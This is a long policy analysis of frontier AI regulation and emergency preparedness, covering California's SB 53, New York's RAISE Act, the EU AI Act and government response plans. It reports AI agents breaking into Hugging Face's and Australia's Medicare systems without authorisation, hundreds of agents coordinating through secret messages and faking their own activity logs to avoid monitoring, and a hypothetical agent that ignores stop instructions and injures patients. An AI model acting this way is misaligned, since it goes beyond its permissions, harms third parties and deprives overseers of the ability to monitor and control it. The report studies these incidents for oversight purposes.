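On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a binding alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

A single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent, so senators never voted on the bill, and the outcome is little evidence of how many would have supported it. Senators often use the procedure to pass bills that nobody opposes, or to make opponents object in public. To pass a disputed bill, Warner would need the slower process of debate and a vote.

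Party loyalty doesn't fully explain the resistance. Two weeks earlier John Kennedy, a Republican, had also sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that it failed too, and Lau and colleagues attribute both defeats to Republican senators. Talks on a joint bill had also stalled. By the morning of the signing, it was unclear whether senators could introduce one before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

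The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Warner has promised to keep pushing his bill.

### An industry standards body

The six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. Three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are already working on a more permanent standards body, which they plan to launch without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

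Shared standards would give auditors a firmer baseline than each company's own minimum, and could make companies easier to compare. But if Meta and SpaceX stay out, the body would not cover two of the developers with the least independent oversight.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation. One such organisation in American finance is FINRA, which writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. It has that power because the law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency supervises it. A body that three companies run on their own would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision, and a member that disliked a standard could presumably leave.

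Working without the government may also expose the companies to lawsuits. In September, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Competitors can usually agree on safety standards without breaking that law. An agreement on when to delay models would be legally riskier, although that kind of standard could matter most for safety.

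## Legal duties in California, New York and the European Union

Companies face no penalty for breaking the White House accord, but several signatories are also subject to laws with penalties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine frontier developers under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The two state laws mostly require companies to publish safety rules, follow them and report serious harm. Only the European law lets an authority order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

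### What SB 53 requires companies to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers covered by the law must still report serious incidents, but its fines apply only to large developers.

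A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, protection of model weights and the risks of internal use. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers need only describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

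Because of the duty to comply, the attorney general could take a company like the fictional Larkfield to court if it released its model before the filters met its framework's 99% requirement. But Larkfield could lower the requirement first. It would then have 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, by which time the model might have been on sale for weeks.

By the day it releases a model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and any role outside evaluators played. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's compliance with its safety framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

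### What the state learns in confidence

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.

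The internal-use summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a late analysis by the California Legislature. SB 53 lets officials share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the governor, lawmakers and the federal government, but does not similarly permit them to share the summaries. That seems backwards, since the summaries are the documents most likely to reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt.

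Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

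If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If the company punishes an employee who then shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway.

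An engineer on a product team who finds a falsified test result wouldn't have this protection, though California's general whistleblower law would still cover a report of illegal conduct. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill late in the process. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how such amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

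Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous employee reports and share those reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone the employee accuses. This could help with a weakness at OpenAI, where Kolter's committee depends heavily on managers for information. A safety tester's complaint should now reach the directors even if the managers in between don't want it to.

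### How New York's law differs

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. The two laws now require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

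The biggest practical difference between New York's RAISE Act and California's law is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York's fines run up to $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Private citizens can't sue under the act. AI Law Wiki says New York exempts academic work and covers only activity within the state, whereas California's law may reach further.

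A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the act. According to Davis Polk, the office shares enforcement with the state attorney general. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it can also write rules. This power could matter more than the shorter deadline. If the first incident reports are too vague to be useful, the office may be able to ask for more detail without waiting for the legislature. In California, SB 53 gives Cal OES rulemaking power mainly to accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's.

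### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The AI Act covers any general-purpose model sold in the EU, wherever its developer is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

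The Code of Practice breaks the duties into more specific steps. A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and, for each new model, a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office therefore sees the developer's reasoning as well as its conclusions, which is more than either state law provides.

On responsibility inside the company, the Code follows the Three Lines Model fairly closely. It asks signatories to assign four jobs:

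| Job | Who might do it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages systemic risk | The board or one of its committees |
| Managing the risk | Executives and the teams under them |
| Advising on the risk and monitoring it | A chief risk officer, or another executive who doesn't also run research or product development |
| Assuring the board that the other arrangements work | A head of internal audit or a board committee |

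The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The restriction on the third job is useful, because a head of research who also monitored the risk would be checking their own launches. But the Code doesn't give any of these people a veto, and a chief executive can overrule the chief risk officer.

Signing the Code is voluntary. More than two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still obey the act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way and can't cite the Code if the AI Office disagrees.

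### What the AI Office can do since August

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to fix a problem or reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The act also lets the Commission restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

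Shortly before that date, the EU amended the act with a law called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed a large part of it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay caused some confusion, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review. The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office somewhat. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office now has sole responsibility for products that a company builds on its own model, so it would supervise both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model behind it.

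The office plans to begin with technical discussions with developers rather than fines. The European Commission calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them. This is sensible for a regulator that still has a lot to learn from the companies, but it means much of the early enforcement will happen in private.

Staffing could constrain the EU AI Office more than legal authority, because without enough testers the office could order access to a model and then struggle to learn much from it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

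### One incident under three laws

Suppose Larkfield is based in California, earns more than $500 million a year, sells its model in Europe and has signed the Code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff discover that one of its agents, which a customer had asked to repair billing software, has broken into hospital networks in Albany and Lyon. The agent ignored instructions to stop. Patients in both hospitals were injured because doctors couldn't open the patients' records.

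The event counts as a critical safety incident in California and New York because Larkfield lost control of a model and people were hurt. It also counts as a serious incident in the EU.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear | Cal OES | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 16 March (15 days) | 9 a.m. on 4 March (72 hours) | Probably 6 March, since the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
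| First report | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Much the same | The harm, the chain of events, the model involved and Larkfield's response |
| Later reports | Optional | Depends on the office's rules | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| What the authority can order | SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to restrict the model | Mainly fines for breaking the act | Documents, access to the model, safeguards, or withdrawal from the market |

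If the agent were still inside the hospitals' systems and putting patients in danger, California's 24-hour rule would also apply, and Larkfield would have to alert the police or another suitable authority by Tuesday morning. For other harms, the Code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. For a developer that hadn't signed the Code, the act's only deadline would be "without undue delay".

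California would learn that something had gone wrong, and its attorney general could sue if Larkfield had reported late, lied or broken its own framework. But if Larkfield had carefully followed a weak framework and reported on time, it might not have violated SB 53, even though patients were in hospital because of its model. The hospitals and patients could still sue it under other laws.

Now suppose the agent broke into both networks but hurt nobody, which is much closer to what happened in 2026. Larkfield might not have to report this to either state, but the Code could still require it to tell the AI Office within five days.

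### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger a report

California's SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

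Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* how an attack of that kind could fall outside the law. Nobody suffered a physical injury and the financial damage was limited, which ruled out three of the four categories and left only deception. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, and the test wasn't designed to make them attack a real company. But it was unclear in July whether they had deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to solve their task. Arnold and Llerena thought it would be even harder to show that the attack demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois, which has passed a similar law, use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws would have the same gap.

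In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation that weakens part of this argument. They found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to avoid monitoring. Cal OES had given its view more than two weeks earlier, so it may not have known this. The question about catastrophic risk would remain, but "yes" is a more reasonable answer than it seemed in July, because hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on another company.

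The basic problem with this definition is that a company can't know whether it must file a report until it establishes whether a model was deceptive and what that implies about future catastrophes. An investigation might take months to answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports should produce this information, and that lawmakers should require them for unexpected or dangerous behaviour even if no one was hurt.

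The investigators also had to accept limits that a regulator with legal powers might have refused. OpenAI gave them access to 18 days of activity, though it had noticed irregularities as early as May. They agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or how well it responded. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't settle whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

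Mission Local reports that SB 53 also didn't cover incidents disclosed later: the break-ins involving Anthropic's and Meta's models, and OpenAI agents' hijacking of a German website in May. The EU's reporting duty already applied in May, though the AI Office couldn't yet enforce it. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI told the office about the hijacking.

### Enforcement so far

No fines are publicly known under SB 53 or the EU's rules for frontier models. The EU has had the power to impose fines under those rules for only four months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He can also question OpenAI under their 2025 agreement, so his office has more ways to get answers from OpenAI than from any other developer.

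Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported to California. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for reports, and the office's first anonymised summary isn't due before January 2027. The number of staff who read the reports isn't public either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

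The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has made the two most specific allegations, both against OpenAI. In February, it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework required them only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. In September, the group said OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

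Neither allegation is known to have led to a lawsuit. They do show how the law can work, since a small group with no access to the company compared a public promise with a public document and found what it considered a breach. But they also suggest that SB 53 gives developers a perverse incentive to word their promises vaguely. OpenAI was open to these complaints because it had promised something fairly specific. When xAI removed the numerical limits from its framework in June 2026, whatever its reasons, it also removed the easiest way for anyone to show that it had broken the framework.

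### Objections from industry and from critics

Developers' main complaint is that they may have to do the same work several times. In 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a testing agreement with CAISI. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected to two later California bills on AI auditing, warning that a separate state regime would add to "regulatory fragmentation" while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

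For now, the duplication between the two states looks manageable. New York copied most of California's requirements, and a developer can put its Californian disclosures in the system card it would publish anyway. Both states can accept an equivalent federal incident report instead of their own. The different deadlines are a nuisance during an emergency, but a company could prepare one detailed report for the earliest deadline and send it to every regulator. The direct cost must also be small for companies with over $500 million in revenue, since California's incident form asks for four pieces of information.

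Cost could become a stronger objection if the laws start to require more. Arnold and Llerena, who want broader reporting, suggest periodic reports for less urgent events so that engineers can fix the problem first. They also warn that a company required to report only the risk assessments it chooses to do has a reason to do fewer of them or make them less thorough. SB 53's rule on internal use has this flaw.

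Critics think existing laws require too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 holds companies mainly to their own commitments and gives the state no systematic way to check whether they keep them. It predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, which has largely been true in the first year. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

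Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the best defence of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait, and that a law that collects evidence can help them write better rules later. They also think California needs to get better at assessing models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the state receiving the evidence, and in the most important case of 2026 the law didn't require OpenAI to provide any.

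State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack.

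California has started to add the missing checks. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both. But the register isn't required until 2029, and the laws mainly regulate who may do an audit. On 18 September, Newsom told state agencies to speed up this work and draft further safety rules, including for the kind of "kill switch" he had rejected two years before (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites cases of AI agents working together to defeat companies' security protocols.

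### Attempts to override the states

Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). The Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) listed the state's frontier AI rules among the protections the order threatened.

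A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. To block one, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, and there is no comprehensive federal AI law for California's SB 53 to conflict with. Developers therefore have to keep complying with state laws unless a court blocks them.

Congress could override the states much more easily. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). No one had formally introduced it by early December. The block would likely cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A single national standard would address the industry's complaint about duplication, and federal agencies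 have national security expertise that states lack. But Congress could replace the state duties with something weaker, since federal testing and the White House accord are both voluntary.

On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to fill several of the gaps in SB 53. It would require developers to assess severe risks before using a model internally, as well as before release. The state would assign outside evaluators to large developers, and Cal OES could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. A second bill, from State Senator Josh Becker, would let Cal OES limit how much computing power a developer uses for frontier research. Newsweek notes that the federal draft could conflict with some of these proposals, so Congress could block them before they take effect.

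## Government emergency plans and the Australian Medicare breach

Incident-reporting laws help in an emergency only if the officials who receive a report know what to do with it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September by writing to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office found out nine days later. The direct damage was minor, but in a much worse case the government would have relied on many of the same people and procedures. Of Australia, Britain, the United States and China, only China is known to have added AI to its national emergency plan. None of the four is known to have published a plan devoted to loss of control over AI.

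### How the news reached Canberra

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then exploited a weakness in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

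The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the Medicare breach the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems were also potentially compromised.

The table gives dates in Australian time. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, the date in California at the time. The 22 September date and the date of the call to the Signals Directorate come from Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

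| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | They start testing whether the weakness is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency |
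| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly criticises OpenAI for the delay |

The email arrived twelve weeks after the breach. For almost eight of those weeks, OpenAI didn't know about the breach either. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, its security team reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs and found it. OpenAI then took four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It later said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

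Waiting until all the facts are known is understandable, but it left the Medicare site exposed. OpenAI knew about a vulnerability in a government server for four weeks without the people responsible for the server knowing, and in that time someone with worse intentions could have found and used it.

OpenAI also missed an easy opportunity to disclose the breach. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman in early September and later said Altman had not mentioned it. Altman may have chosen not to raise it, or his staff may not have told him. The second possibility would be worrying in a different way, since the chief executive makes OpenAI's final decisions on safety.

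The government was also slow to respond. Services Australia's security staff treated the email like any other report of a software flaw. They checked that the flaw existed, started fixing it and told their managers, which is the right way to handle most messages to such an inbox. But OpenAI had also disclosed in the email that an AI model had broken in, and the officials responsible for AI safety and for national cyber coordination did not learn this for nine days. The agency took twelve days to ask for details, although OpenAI had offered in the email to brief it and provide evidence.

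The government must have known about the general danger. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) publicly highlighted the Hugging Face attack as an example of the emerging risks from AI agents. It didn't know that another OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government site a month earlier. The staff who read the inbox had apparently not been told to pass on reports of such incidents immediately.

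### Which crisis arrangements applied

Australia organises its emergency planning around the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, which names a lead minister and a lead agency for each type of hazard. An appendix to the Australian National Audit Office's audit of the framework, *Auditor-General Report No.5 2024–25* (2024), lists these responsibilities as of September 2024.

AI incidents have no category of their own, and the closest is cyber incidents. If a cyber incident amounts to a national crisis, the Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan* applies, and the Minister for Cyber Security is in charge.

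It isn't publicly known whether ministers activated the cyber plan for the Medicare breach. They had a fair reason not to, since the plan is for crises and Albanese later described the breach's direct implications as minor. In a smaller incident, the affected agency usually fixes the problem itself and brings in the Signals Directorate, which is roughly what Services Australia did.

The government ordered a review by its own agencies, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published as the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review concluded that existing processes were well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity but not for identifying or responding to a novel incident like this one. Because officials were unsure how novel the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early enough. The review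 called for better information sharing between the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

The internal review found that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method, but it was also fairly frank about the government's own role. It warned that more incidents were likely and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had since disclosed comparable ones in other countries.

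### OpenAI's apology and Australia's proposals

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation, and that it should have responded better. It promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local task force, and offered to work with the government on how developers should disclose such incidents. At an Australian inquiry, it again conceded that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

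On 10 November, ministers announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator, with legislation due in 2027. As Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes them, the plans would let the regulator impose significant penalties on a company that:

- breaches mandatory safety and security obligations
- refuses independent checks of its models
- doesn't rapidly notify the government of a cybersecurity incident

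The AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department, would carry out the independent checks.

The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but some commit it only to examining options. One is that it "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, including cases of misaligned behaviour, within a fixed time. Another is that it "explore" ways to support timely reports. The ministers' own announcement on 10 November was firmer.

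A duty to notify rapidly would have addressed only the four weeks in which OpenAI knew about the breach and didn't disclose it. In the eight weeks before that, the company had nothing to report because it hadn't looked. To address that earlier delay, the law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during training and testing. The agent was also internal to an American company, so the new institute will miss agents like it if it checks only models on sale in Australia.

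Several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted, but this would be difficult because hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have meant the agent to break in. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company would be guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions without deciding what an AI model intends. Courts would still have to decide which steps are reasonable, and AI developers disagree about that.

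The Australian Computer Society, a body for technology workers that publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find people who could test models and investigate incidents. The society has a professional interest in the answer, but the question is a good one, since even Britain's AISI took years to build its technical staff.

The review also recommended encouraging frontier developers to open research and safety operations in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. Local staff would be easier to reach in an emergency. But the companies could also gain leverage over the government, which may be slower to fine a company whose investment it is trying to attract.

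### What four governments have in writing

Most of a government's plans for a serious AI emergency may be classified, so the public record may be a poor guide to what it would do. The record does show what developers, hospitals and data centre operators have been able to read in advance, which matters because many of them would have to take part in the response.

| | AI in public plans | Who would lead | Power to stop a system |
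|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No category of its own in the crisis framework | The cyber security minister, if it counts as a cyber incident | Some powers over critical infrastructure, not written for frontier AI |
| Britain | A long-term risk in the 2023 risk register | No lead publicly named for loss of control | Temporary emergency regulations, in principle |
| United States | Included in an assessment of catastrophic risks and in cyber planning | No lead publicly named for loss of control | Export controls, which took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline |
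| China | Listed in the national emergency plan | Probably the internet regulator | Regulators can suspend a public AI service |

China was the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, which Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler wrote before the Medicare breach. They are from Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on large-scale risks. By their account, China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set out severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response.

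*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China developed its emergency planning for AI. In September 2024, prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, joined foreign colleagues in urging governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. By December, TC260, a national standards committee, had drafted an emergency response guide for generative AI services, and it issued the final version in September 2025.

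The same committee produced China's AI Safety Governance Framework and updated it that September. Unlike the emergency guide, the framework is mainly about prevention. It describes the possibility of AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and seeking power over people, and recommends technical and management measures against a wide range of AI risks. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

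China's lead in written plans is easy to overstate. The national plan lists AI, so officials know they should prepare, but the listing doesn't give them a way to contain a model that resists control. The emergency guide covers generative AI services, which may not include a model that a developer uses only in its own research. Still, a Chinese official who received a message like OpenAI's email would have a severity scale to consult.

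Britain's National Risk Register described AI in 2023 as a chronic risk, one that gradually weakens the economy or national security. Only the register's acute risks, such as a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, come with worst-case scenarios that emergency planners can prepare for. The government has since moved chronic risks into a separate document. Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for its effects on jobs or misinformation, but much less for a sudden event, such as an AI agent escaping.

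British ministers could fall back on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows them to make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to people's welfare or national security. They could presumably use these to order a British data centre to switch off its machines. But governments have been very reluctant to use the power, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a British order would be hard to enforce against a model running in Texas.

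The US government has mostly planned for AI within broader plans. In 2022 Congress required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and the version that the research organisation RAND prepared in 2024 covered AI along with hazards such as nuclear war. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to add AI to their playbooks for cyber incidents. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works with officials on emergency preparedness, says no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The nonprofit has an interest in making this claim, but no agency has published such a plan.

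In June, the US government showed with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it can get a model switched off within hours. But export controls would be poorly suited to stopping American staff from running a dangerous model inside an American company, where loss of control might well begin.

The American and British governments have better contacts with developers than Australia had in September. CAISI and AISI test unreleased models, so their staff know whom to call at each company. The White House's Super Intelligence Force is also building an early warning system for breaches. Officials can use these contacts in an emergency, although the governments set them up for other purposes and developers take part voluntarily.

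There is even less public evidence of governments practising for an AI emergency. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran an exercise on an AI security incident with companies in June 2024. The think tank RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to an acute AI crisis. Their recommendations are not binding. There is no prominent public example of any of the four countries' governments rehearsing a loss of control over AI with the developers who would have to help end it.

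### RAND's study of loss of control

The most thorough public treatment of the problem is *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a 61-page RAND report. It examines what is missing at each stage of an incident, from detection through escalation to containment.

| Stage | What was missing in July 2025 | Main proposals |
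|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agreement on which abilities and warning signs matter; independent checks on developers' own monitoring | A shared definition and criteria, better tests, tracking of computing resources |
| Escalation | A threshold at which an incident triggers an emergency response | Escalation protocols that developers rehearse, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers |
| Containment | Methods that work against a capable AI which already controls significant resources | Fast and flexible containment measures, more research, better protection of model weights |

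The Medicare breach wasn't a loss of control. The agent went well beyond its task, but it did not resist anyone, and nothing suggests that OpenAI would have had trouble stopping it. But the breach illustrates the detection gap. RAND's researchers worried that governments depended on developers' monitoring with little independent validation, and OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach for almost two months. An agent trying to hide would presumably have been harder to find than this one, which was looking for health statistics.

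Some of the study's escalation proposals have since become law. California and the EU now require reports of serious incidents, and California also protects some employees who raise concerns. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the kind of internal protocol that Somani and colleagues wanted.

The missing threshold is harder to fix. All of those measures end with a report to an official or a pause inside a company. No public rule sets out when a report becomes a national emergency, who declares it, or whether the developer must then follow the government's instructions. The threshold is hard to write because an early incident may look trivial. If it depends on deaths or financial losses, it will be reached too late for an AI that is still quietly gathering resources. If it depends on behaviour, such as an agent copying itself without permission, officials may face many false alarms as agents become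 more common. A sensible compromise would have two levels. Unauthorised copying or hiding from monitors would be enough to bring the relevant experts together, and evidence that the developer can't stop the system would be enough to invoke emergency powers.

Containment is the weakest part of emergency preparedness, and better planning can only partly fix it because some of the problem requires research. According to the study, conventional tools such as firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if the AI acquires substantial resources before anyone notices. A government can decide in advance who may order a data centre to shut down, but that order achieves little if copies of the model are running in places nobody has identified.

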